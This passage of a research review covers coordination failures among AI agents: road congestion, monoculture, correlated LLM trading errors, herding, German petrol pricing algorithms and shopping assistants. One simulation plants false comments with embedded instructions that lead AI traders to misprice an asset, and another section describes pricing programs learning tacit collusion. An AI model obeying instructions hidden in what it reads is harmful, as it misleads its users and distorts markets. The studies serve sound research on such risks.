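The warning said that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch, so the emptier road might become congested. Coin flips would have averaged 60.8 minutes, better than any of the broadcasts.

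### Why the warning defeats itself

With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would need 26.4 minutes and save about 69 minutes, so this is not an equilibrium. Yet the agents stayed on the crowded road in all ten runs when the runs were extended to 100 days.

An agent that expects the others to rush to the emptier road has good reason to stay where it is. But if all 50 agents reason this way, nobody moves, which makes their prediction false, and the next day's broadcast names the same road with the same warning. Experience hardly corrected the agents in runs with 20 of them. Those that had a slow trip switched roads the next day only 3% of the time, and the few that had a fast trip went straight back to the crowded road.

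If every agent reasoned one step further and concluded that the others would stay, they would all move to the empty road, and the problem would remain. Identical agents reach the same conclusion, and any choice they all make is the wrong one, so they need some difference between them or some randomness. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) proves that in games where identical players have to choose different actions, they cannot get the best result without choosing randomly.

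The agents' stated reasons fit this explanation. In one run with the warning, 89% of the reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. But a model's stated reason may not describe how it reached its choice.

Giving the agents more information did not reliably shorten trips. When Ezaki and colleagues added the previous day's travel times to the warning, the average trip fell only from 95 to 86 minutes. Adding them to the tip alone raised the average from 64 to 80 minutes, because too many agents then took the emptier road.

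Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none of them. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when all the agents saw only travel times, 95 when all received the warning, and 65 when five received the warning and the others saw travel times. About 70% of agents that see travel times take the emptier road, compared with 4% of those that receive the warning. If 30% of the agents get the warning, about half of the group takes the emptier road (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4% ≈ 50%). The best proportion would probably differ for other models.

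### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in 12 groups of 20. Half the groups saw travel times and half saw the tip with the warning. Both halves averaged about 62 minutes, the same as if the 20 drivers in each group had chosen by coin flip.

Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, and these habits largely cancelled out. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents took the recommended road less than 10% of the time, compared with only 11 of 120 people. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the people earned a bonus for short trips and their instructions did not ask them to think about other drivers' reactions.

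Another 240 people shared the roads with agents. All of them received the tip and the warning, and each group again had 20 drivers.

| Agents in the group | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

If 15 agents all take one road, they need 80 minutes each. The five people can then bring the group average down to 70 minutes at best, by all taking the other road, where they need 40 minutes each. People came close to doing this, taking the emptier road 91% of the time. They probably learned to do so from their own travel times, since they were poor at judging how many agents they faced. When a quarter of the drivers were agents, people guessed 63% on average.

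People therefore reduced the total delay, but the agents bore nearly all of the delay that remained. If the same thing happened outside the experiment, people who let an agent choose for them would be delayed more than people who chose for themselves. The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from the table, because the researchers first filled the groups that needed the most people, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

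### When acting alike helps

Similarity helps when agents need to make the same choice. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, some would be rewarded for matching a partner's answer, and others would be rewarded for giving a different one. People had human partners, and each model's partner was a copy of itself. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

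| | People | Copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| No reason to match or differ | 14% | 58% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% |

Ballestero and colleagues distinguish primary algorithmic monoculture, the similarity agents show without any incentive, from strategic algorithmic monoculture, in which agents become more or less alike in response to incentives. The models did become less alike when differing was rewarded, but they started out so similar that they still often failed to differ. The failure rate ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B.

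Pairing different models reduced agreement in all three versions of the task, which helped when partners had to differ and hurt when they had to match. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, had the same effect. On average, though, models remained worse than people at differing and better at matching.

Similarity between AI agents can do substantial harm even when no road or server is overloaded. Ballestero and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two firms whose AI agents screen applicants using either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative. Half of the applicants are highly productive. If both agents read the same type of document, they make the same mistakes, and 69% of the workers hired are highly productive, compared with 73% if the agents read different types.

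Even copies of one model do not always choose the same convention when they should. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents chose inconsistently between two conventions and that irrelevant changes in wording affected their choices.

### Do more capable models do better?

Several studies of this question use the El Farol bar problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. Each week, customers decide independently whether to go. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) explain in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* that attendance tends to stay near the crowding limit if customers predict it in different ways. If they all use the same method, they may all go or all stay home. In the related minority game, players choose between two sides, and those on the less popular side win.

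In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had four agents compete for a resource that could serve two. Groups of larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin flip would overload it in 31.25%, because three or four of them would request it in 5 of the 16 equally likely combinations. But the runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how the researchers added randomness, so model size may not explain the gap. Personality clearly mattered. Among three agents competing for one place, a group of optimists overloaded it in 89% of rounds and a cautious group in 25%.

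*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in groups of seven small models, variety and learning increased overload when the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, and reduced it when the resource could serve more. "Intelligence" here refers to that variety and learning, not to a more capable model. The simplest group also had an advantage, because its members made random requests at a rate set to match the capacity, which the other agents did not know. The result is therefore stronger evidence that well-chosen randomness helps than that intelligence does harm.

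Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about leading models. They told each of 13 models that it was playing against copies of itself, and compared the results with the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat this benchmark in nearly all the two-player games. Several of the 11 smaller models came close to the worst possible result in games where the players had to make different choices, and size made no consistent difference among the 11. The study did not test the two leading models in larger groups because of the cost, so they may not do as well when many agents are choosing between roads.

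Ezaki and colleagues found that reasoning had mixed effects. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, its average trip under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, did worse with reasoning. It crowded onto one road even without the warning, and the average trip took 92 minutes instead of 68. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the emptier road more after a warning, but their average trips lengthened by only about 3 and 5 minutes, and neither settled on a single road.

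Part of the disagreement may come from ignoring how many other agents are equally capable. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) varied the number of more capable agents in an 11-agent minority game, where agents in the minority gained a point each round and the rest lost one. A single agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.11 points more per round than the others, which ran the weaker Flash-Lite. With two or three Pro agents the advantage disappeared, and with six, the Pro agents scored 0.33 points less per round than the others. Six agents are a majority, so when they favor the same choice, they tend to lose.

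A group of only the stronger model lost 0.40 points per round, compared with 0.26 for the weaker model and about 0.25 for coin flips. This was a small pilot with one to three runs for each mix, so the single Pro agent's advantage could be chance. Still, one plausible way to reconcile the results is that a better model may be good at predicting a crowd of other models, but this helps less as its own copies make up more of the crowd.

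### Ways to make agents differ

Coin flips would nearly solve the two-road problem, but language models are poor at using them. Chong and colleagues gave every agent a private random number. The obvious rule was to pick one side if the number was below one half and the other side otherwise. The stronger model's choices matched this rule only 58% of the time, against 50% by chance, and the model did not regain its advantage. Mori and Johnson suggest leaving the reasoning to the model and the random choice to ordinary software.

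Agents can also coordinate by using roles that everyone knows. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model divide up targets without communicating. Calling one agent the leader and the other the follower did not help by itself, because the labels did not specify which targets each agent should take. Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice helped somewhat, but when the agents had to choose different targets, the predictions were right only about 30% of the time.

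The researchers then told each agent to work out how to divide the whole task, using information all the agents could see, and to take the part that matched its role. Success across their tests rose to 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for agents that predicted their partners. With two identical roads, drivers with odd account numbers could take one and those with even numbers the other. No driver would gain by breaking such a rule alone, so it would need little enforcement. But every agent would have to know the rule, and agents from rival companies may not share one.

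### From a game to deployed agents

Real agents have different users, destinations and instructions, which may spread them out without special effort. Results from games also depend heavily on the set-up. One of two rewordings of Ezaki and colleagues' warning produced a weaker effect, with an average trip of 83 minutes. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents sharing network capacity tended to cooperate when they played several rounds and the instructions did not present the game as a contest. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents could talk to each other, and attendance settled only slightly above the limit, according to Mori and Johnson.

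The two-road experiment therefore can't be used to predict how often deployed agents will crowd together, but it does show that testing one agent at a time can miss the problem. It is sensible for one agent to avoid a road because others may rush there, so a tester would have no reason to object. The crowding appears only when 50 agents give that answer at once. Google likewise had to study whole cities in its trial with real drivers.

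Testing large groups can require a lot of computation if every agent consults a model in every round. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking a model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program. Hundreds of these programs can run together with little computation, and developers can read and reject a strategy before anyone uses it.

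The tests cover social dilemmas, such as whether to contribute to a shared fund, in groups of up to 256 agents. In a further simulation, users copied the models and instructions that earned others more. Larger groups became mostly selfish, and everyone in them did poorly. A developer that tests only helpful versions of its model could miss this, because users may later choose selfish ones.

Willis and colleagues also cite a real case of overload, in which AI crawlers competing for training data accidentally knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. Tests of agent populations would be most useful if they matched the mix of agents that share a resource in practice. A developer can easily test copies of its own model but may not know which models its customers' competitors use. Ezaki and colleagues have not yet tested groups that combine different models under the same warning, so it is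 unclear how much variety would keep both roads in use.

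## AI traders that make the same mistake

The agents in the two-road experiment lost time by crowding onto one road. Traders who act alike can similarly push an asset's price away from its value. If traders err independently, most of their mistakes cancel out, but if they rely on similar AI models, the mistakes may add up. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measures how alike language models trade and simulates the effect on prices.

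### Errors that do not cancel out

Suppose a share is worth $120 but trades at $100, so that buying it moves the price towards its true value. Ross and colleagues split each trader's action into two parts. The first is the buying or selling predicted from the $20 gap alone, given how strongly that trader usually responds to such gaps. The second is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend, a news story or a shortage of cash. This residual does not reliably move the price towards the share's true value, though it may be sensible.

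Let σ² be the variance of one trader's residual, *N* the number of traders and *ρ* the average correlation between two traders' residuals. The variance of the average residual is then

(1 − *ρ*)σ²/*N* + *ρ*σ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second does not.

| Number of traders | Variance if *ρ* = 0 | Variance if *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² |
| 10 | 0.1σ² | 0.55σ² |
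| 1,000 | 0.001σ² | 0.5005σ² |

Going from 10 traders to 1,000 removes 99% of the variance in their average error if their errors are independent, but only 9% if the correlation between them is one half. Economists call the part that adding traders cannot remove non-diversifiable risk.

### Do better models err alike?

To estimate the correlation, the researchers showed seven models 64 market scenarios with different price gaps, trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario. The variance that would remain in a very large group was 0.010, about half of a single model's 0.021.

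Pairs of models with higher scores on general tests had more strongly correlated residuals. General capability and whether the same company made both models together accounted for 48% to 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs, depending on the test. Having the same maker had no significant effect on its own. Ross and colleagues suggest that capable models may learn the same patterns from overlapping data, or that training on human preferences may make their answers more alike, but they did not test either explanation.

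The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six pairs. Averaging five answers also removes random variation, so single trades would be less alike. Because the residual includes responses to trends and analysts' opinions, some of the correlation may reflect good models drawing the same reasonable conclusion.

Higher correlation does not necessarily mean higher risk, since better models may also have smaller residuals. If *ρ* doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 while σ² falls from 1 to 0.4, the part of the residual variance that does not diversify away falls from 0.30 to 0.24. The regressions show that *ρ* rises with capability, but they do not test whether *ρ*σ² also rises.

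### The same agreement with good and bad information

The market simulation had one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90 over 100 rounds. Copies of a single AI model traded alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. For each of three models, prices stayed closer to the true value as AI traders replaced noise traders. With only AI traders, the average pricing error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded more cautiously. Acting alike helped here because the traders had sound information and all bought when the asset was too cheap.

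In a second simulation, every AI trader read the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. A trader who followed this advice would value an asset worth 120 at about 92 to 96, and so would sell it at 100 instead of buying. The pricing error in a market with only AI traders reached five to seven times that in a market with only noise traders.

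When the comments were generic and mixed, every order the AI traders placed moved the price in the right direction. With the false comments, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Sonnet. Ross and colleagues call the comments adversarial, but a faulty data feed, or a mistaken report that every news service repeats, could mislead the traders in the same way even if no one meant harm.

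However, the comments included an instruction, so the test partly measures how readily models follow instructions. It also had only three runs for each condition, and the first simulation had five. The models were small or medium-sized, and newer ones have since overtaken them. Real markets have many linked assets and some traders with other sources of information, who could profit by correcting the error. Each simulated market contained copies of only one model, so the simulations cannot show how much a mix of models would help.

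### Why firms might share a model anyway

A firm may have good reason to use the same model as its rivals even if all of them would be better off with different ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or use an algorithm that is slightly more accurate. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so the firm that hires second has to take the next candidate on it. If the second firm uses its own evaluators instead, it gets an independent ranking, which may correct the first firm's mistake.

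For example, suppose that three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own evaluators rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors in which small mistakes are likelier than large ones, the average values of the two firms' hires are as follows, with firm A's first:

| | B uses its own evaluators | B uses the algorithm |
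|---|---|---|
| **A uses its own evaluators** | 6.21, 6.21 | 6.14, 6.38 |
| **A uses the algorithm** | 6.38, 6.14 | 6.18, 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both use it than when neither does. This is a social dilemma, in which both firms lose even though the algorithm works as well as promised.

The loss in this example is only about 0.5%, and if the algorithm were right 61% of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a harmful algorithm exists for any level of human accuracy, but not that the harm is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

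Ross and colleagues point out that trading firms have a similar incentive to choose the most capable model available. The hiring results may understate the problem in a financial market, where one mistaken trade changes the price everyone else sees.

### AI models herd less than professionals

In 2009, Cipriani and Guarino published an experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader had a private signal that was correct 70% of the time and could see earlier trades. Traders herd when they ignore their own signal and copy the majority. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated the experiment with four language models.

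| | Professionals | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal, first version | 46% | 61% |
| Followed their own signal, second version | 51% | 97% |
| Traded the same way whatever the signal | about 20% | 0–9% |

In the first version, traders always do best by following their own signal. In the second, the price reacts slowly to trades, so copying the majority is sometimes more profitable. The models never copied the majority, although it would have been the best choice in more than a third of cases. When they ignored their own signal in the first version, they went against the majority.

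The AI traders avoided herding partly because most of them made the same mistake. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, they valued the asset from their private signal alone. In one round, four traders had sold and one had bought, and the price had fallen to about 15.5. An agent with a bad signal still bought, reasoning that a 30% chance of 100 is worth 30. It overlooked what the four sales suggested about other traders' signals. Only Llama 3 often took the trading history into account.

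Hansen and Lee also told the models when copying would be most profitable. In the second version, the models then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Firms that tune their models for profit may therefore bring back some of the herding that the untuned models avoided.

These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues because herding and correlated error differ. A trader who herds disregards private information to copy others. The AI traders in the simulated market made the same error because they had all read the same comments, and they could have made it without seeing one another's trades. *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026) calls the first behavior intentional herding and the second unintentional herding.

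In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song had AI agents trade on past cryptocurrency prices. The agents could not communicate, but each also retrieved documents. As the share of documents they had in common rose from none to all, the average correlation between their trades rose from 0.04 to 0.41. Their profits did not systematically improve.

How much comfort the herding experiment offers therefore depends on how much private information AI traders have. Discussing Hansen and Lee's paper at a financial stability conference, Liu noted that almost all the information available to AI is public and asked what would then not count as herding. The human results also predate 2009, and professionals may behave differently now.

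Other tests give mixed results. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated stock market in which agents whose profiles inclined them to follow the crowd did so when they ran on Qwen, but not on the three other models. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarise a study that found models largely copied any analyst's rating in a report, even a fake one.

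### What is known of live markets

In the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms that followed similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. Those algorithms were not language models, and there is little evidence yet of how language models affect real prices.

In a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions, and 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions (cited by Kohli, 2026, in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*). Perhaps few of these tools trade on their own. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) expects them to work mostly as supervised assistants in the near term. Human review could catch some shared errors, unless the reviewers rely on the same news.

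Researchers have begun to study agents that trade with real money. In one public contest, Alpha Arena, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives and most lost money, but six accounts are too few to show how thousands would affect prices. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) follows agents from four model families in live markets and records what each one saw before it acted. The agents picked up the same stock phrases from shared boards, which suggests that conventions can spread among them.

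### What supervisors can see

Financial supervisors have worried about this for several years. In 2023, Bank of England staff warned that neither firms nor their supervisors could easily predict the effect on markets if several firms traded with opaque models (Axios, *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability*, 2023). A Federal Reserve official said in November 2025 that generative AI in trading could "both increase and decrease financial stability."

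Supervisors' records show what a firm ordered and when, but if an AI agent placed the order, there are no written rules that explain why. As Ren and colleagues point out, the agent's own explanation may be wrong, and the supplier may have changed the model since the firm tested it. A supervisor could therefore see that many firms sold at once without knowing whether they had used the same model or read the same false report. US guidance on managing model risk, revised in April 2026, leaves out generative and agentic AI. The European Union's markets regulator holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy, but no firm's records can show what the rest of the market is doing.

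One measure of similar trading compares how one-sided a group's trades in a stock are with what one would expect by chance. If half of all trades are purchases but 70% of the funds trading a stock are buying it, the measure is 20 percentage points, less an allowance for chance. Another measure is the correlation between agents' positions. Neither distinguishes copying from a shared reaction to news, and Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied either to live trading by AI agents.

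Similar trades may also be a late sign of trouble. In *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, Qiu and Han (2026) argue that models with similar internal representations of the market may make different forecasts in calm periods but similar ones in a crisis. They propose measuring how similar the representations are. Their argument is still a hypothesis, and a supervisor would need access to the models' inner workings to make this measurement.

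### Different models or different rules

The obvious remedy is for traders to use different models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) favours limiting dependence on any single model before problems occur, because its mathematical model shows that monitoring cannot remove a risk that everyone shares. Lee also co-wrote the herding study. Ross and colleagues suggest training models to behave differently from one another or requiring firms to disclose which model they use, but they tested neither. Their results suggest that buying models from different companies may not be enough.

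Kohli tested several remedies in a simulation of wealth management, where AI systems choose investments for many clients and automated rules sell when risk rises. One provider accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. At that concentration, the clients' accounts reflect about as much variety of opinion as two independent investors would. Even if many small providers shared the market equally, the variety would rise only to that of 3.5 independent investors, because Kohli uses an estimate by Ross and colleagues to assume that different models' views are correlated.

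The benefit of having a variety of providers depends on where the error starts. The table shows the simulated market's largest fall after AI systems misread the news for five days.

| Who makes the error | One provider has 80% of accounts | Ten equal providers |
|---|---|---|
| The largest provider | 1.05% | 0.19% |
| All providers | 1.22% | 1.28% |

Using a variety of providers limits the damage from one provider's mistake, but not from a mistake they all make. In the simulation, variety also did not reduce market-wide selling in the worst weeks. Opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another, while the large sell-offs came from automated rules that made many accounts cut their risk at once.

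Changing those rules worked better. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, giving accounts different thresholds for selling reduced the AI systems' effect on the market by 52%, and spreading each sale over five days reduced it by 24%. Combining both changes with a cap on daily AI trading in times of stress reduced it by 63% at no measurable cost to clients. Adding random noise to each system's opinions, another idea that Ross and colleagues raise, backfired. It led to far more trading, and at the highest noise level it left clients worse off by the equivalent of 2.26% a year.

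Kohli also built a warning index from the AI systems' total trades, public prices and an estimate of how much trades move prices. It predicted 56% of the variation in later sell-offs across simulated markets, while the concentration of providers predicted none of it. Supervisors do not yet collect the trade totals, but trading platforms could supply them without revealing any client's trades.

The simulated accounts follow fixed rules and do not run on language models. Half of them sell automatically when volatility rises, which is an assumption, not a measurement. If real AI advisers read the same alarming report and told most clients to leave the stock market, their advice would move money out of stocks, not just between them. A shared misjudgement could then cause a general sell-off even without automatic selling rules.

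## German petrol prices: a public database and pricing algorithms

Programs that set shop prices can keep those prices too high because each program has learned how its rivals react. This can happen without any error, whereas AI traders can push a price away from an asset's value when they share an error. The best-known evidence on pricing programs comes from German petrol stations, whose prices go into a public database.

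### When a price cut stops paying

Suppose two neighbouring petrol stations each sell 500 litres an hour at 10 cents a litre above cost, so each earns €50 an hour. One then cuts its price by a cent for 24 hours. If every driver goes there, it earns €90 an hour until its rival matches the cut. After that, they share the customers equally again and each earns €45 an hour.

If the rival takes *T* hours to respond, the cut changes the first station's profit for the day by

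40*T* − 5(24 − *T*) = 45*T* − 120 euros

The cut pays only if *T* is more than two hours and 40 minutes. The station gains €15 if its rival takes three hours to respond, but loses €112.50 if the rival takes ten minutes. If both stations respond that fast, neither has a reason to cut, and the margin stays at 10 cents without any agreement between them. The sellers have escaped a social dilemma by punishing cuts quickly, and drivers pay higher prices as a result.

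A program can learn to do this without anyone intending it. Many pricing programs use reinforcement learning, meaning they try different actions and repeat the ones that have earned the most. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Marty and Warin, 2025) describes a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which such programs competed on price, each designed only to maximise its own profit. The programs learned to keep prices high, respond to a rival's cut with a short price war, and then return to high prices.

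Economists disagree about how general this is. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) models firms that leave pricing to a program until its next update, and finds that some collusion is inevitable. Because the program fixes how the firm will respond to rivals, its threat to match a price cut is credible. In other models, better demand forecasts also let a firm see when a price cut would be most profitable, which makes high prices harder to sustain.

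High prices also don't prove that a program has learned to punish its rivals. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two firms that consider only their current profit and estimate demand with ordinary statistics, so neither can threaten the other. Their prices still sometimes rise to collusive levels before competition brings them down again.

### Finding the stations that used an algorithm

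Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies its effect on margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost. No public record shows which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from prices.

Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week with the sharpest change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them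 in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were starting to advertise the software.

A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a well-run station may be more likely to buy new software and might have raised its margin anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that headquarters often helps pay for new technology. This isolates the part of adoption that comes from the brand's decision rather than the station's own circumstances.

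| Stations | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| All adopters, on average | about +15% |
| Adopters with no rival nearby | no increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, only some adopt | no increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, all adopt | almost +40% |

Margins rose only where stations had rivals, and in small markets only when every rival had also adopted the software. If the software raised margins only by forecasting demand better, stations without rivals should have benefited too. The rise was about as large as the effects that earlier research had found when petrol stations coordinated their prices.

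After all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but not more likely to follow a price increase. This matches the two-station example, in which fast responses make price cuts unprofitable.

### How far to trust the result

The study's estimates have changed between versions, though the direction of the result has stayed the same. Hammond and colleagues cite the 2020 working paper, which had smaller estimates. In the next version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three habits instead of four to identify about 30% of stations as adopters. A talk by Ershov, announced by the marketing research institute MSI (2024), gave a lower figure for small markets than the 2023 summary.

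| Version | Average effect | Effect where all stations adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 working paper | 9% (stations with rivals) | 28% |
| 2021 working paper | 9% | 38% |
| 2023 summary of the accepted paper | about 15% | almost 40% |
| 2024 talk | not given | 30% |

A range of 30–40% is therefore safer than any single figure for small markets where everyone adopted. In the 2021 version, margins in two-station markets rose by 3.2 cents a litre and prices rose by 4 cents, which adds €2 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank.

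The biggest uncertainty is which stations used the software. A new manager or a new local rival could also change how a station sets prices, and mistakes in classifying stations could bias the estimates in either direction. The finding that adopters respond faster to rivals is also partly circular, because a faster response is one of the four signs used to identify them. Circularity doesn't explain why adopters became quicker to match cuts but not increases, or why margins rose only where all the stations had adopted the software.

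The brand-based method can also mislead, because a headquarters may change its pricing policy when it introduces pricing software, and the method would attribute both effects to the software. Anyone who attributes the effect to a policy change would still have to explain why it disappears when one station in a market has not adopted the software.

The rise in prices is better established than the mechanism behind it. In the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing software, which would fit programs that learn slowly. But the data ended in December 2018, so stations that adopted in mid-2017 provide only about six months of higher margins to observe. The researchers also can't tell whether neighbouring stations bought the same software. If they did, a shared supplier might have aligned their prices without any learning. Clark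 and Ershov recommend a census of the software in use, and say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any supplier or petrol brand.

### A database that both sides can read

Since August 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, part of the national competition authority. The unit passes the prices on to websites, apps and car navigation systems. Germany set up the system because of concern about high prices and tacit collusion. The study depended on this data, which also let a pricing program track every rival's prices across the country.

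The two-station example shows how this can help either side. A price cut attracts only drivers who hear about it. If a share *s* of the rival's customers switch, the cut changes the day's profit by 45*sT* − 120 euros. Published prices increase *s*, because drivers can find the cheaper station, but they may also reduce *T*, because the rival finds out sooner. With some invented values, the results are as follows:

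| | Customers who switch | Rival's response time | Gain from a price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No database | 20% | 12 hours | −€12 |
| Database that drivers use | 60% | 6 hours | €42 |
| Database that drivers ignore | 20% | 6 hours | −€66 |
| Database that drivers and algorithms use | 60% | 10 minutes | −€115.50 |

Studies of real price disclosure rules have found both higher and lower margins. In 2012, Chile began requiring stations to post their prices on a government website. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) found that margins then rose by about a tenth on average, and rose most where drivers looked up prices least. *Price Transparency Against Market Power* (Montag and Winter, 2019) compared German stations with French ones and found that German margins fell after the database opened. Local radio reports of fuel prices strengthened the effect.

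Both studies suggest that publishing prices helps drivers when enough of them act on the information. The effect probably also depends on what sellers already knew. Stations display their prices on large signs, so a rival across the street learns little from a database, but a driver across town may learn a lot.

The German estimate covers a period before pricing software was widely available, so it may not describe the market today. Once programs respond to price cuts within minutes, drivers' searches can't offset the effect of that quick response. In the example, a price cut that rivals match after ten minutes loses money even if every driver switches.

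Unlike Germany, Austria shows only the cheapest half of stations in its price apps, according to Haucap (2026) in *Stellungnahme für die Anhörung im Ausschuss für Wirtschaft und Energie*, a statement to the German parliament. Stations then compete to appear in the apps, and Haucap cites a study of the German market that finds this increases competition. The rule probably does more to inform drivers than to hide price cuts from rivals, because stations that cut their prices remain visible. A regulator could go further by collecting all prices but delaying their release to competitors, though it would be hard to keep live prices from rivals, which can use the same apps as drivers.

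### Germany's noon rule

On 1 April 2026, after the Iran war had driven up fuel prices, Germany adopted another part of the Austrian system. Stations may now raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. The rule was meant to make prices easier to compare, and researchers could use the database to check its effect almost immediately.

ZEW's *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation* (2026) reports on two German research institutes' study of about 15,000 petrol stations. Retail margins on petrol rose by around 6 cents a litre, and smaller chains and independent stations raised theirs the most. Prices peaked once a day instead of seven or eight times, so drivers knew when petrol would be cheap but had fewer chances to buy it at a low price.

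The study covers only the two weeks before and after the change. Petrol prices had also been slow to react to the war, so some of the increase may have been a delayed adjustment. But later reports are no more favourable. According to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, the government's first review found steadier prices but probably not lower ones. In September, the upper house of parliament considered whether to abolish the rule (ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026)).

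The two-station example suggests one reason for the disappointing results. The rule slows price increases, but a rival can still match a cut at once, so *T* stays the same. A cut also becomes riskier, because the station can't reverse it before the next noon. Haucap warned before the vote that stations would have less reason to cut prices in the afternoon if this reduced their margin for the night. He also cautioned against an Austrian plan to allow increases only three times a week, since sellers usually find it easier to coordinate when prices change less often.

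The main problem may be refineries rather than stations. Haucap attributes most of the market power in the fuel business to refineries, which neither the noon rule nor a limit on pricing software would affect.

### AI shopping assistants

An AI assistant that searches on drivers' behalf might restore the pressure on sellers, depending on how it chooses. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates an online shop in which an assistant picks one of six products for a customer. The platform ranks the products and decides which ones get a badge, while sellers write the descriptions and can pay for a better position. The platform and the sellers learn by trial and error what earns them the most, without ever communicating.

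The simulated assistant has weaknesses that researchers have measured in language models, especially a preference for products near the top of a list. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the list 77% of the time. Consumer surplus in the simulation is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learns to exploit the assistant | Consumer surplus | Change |
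|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

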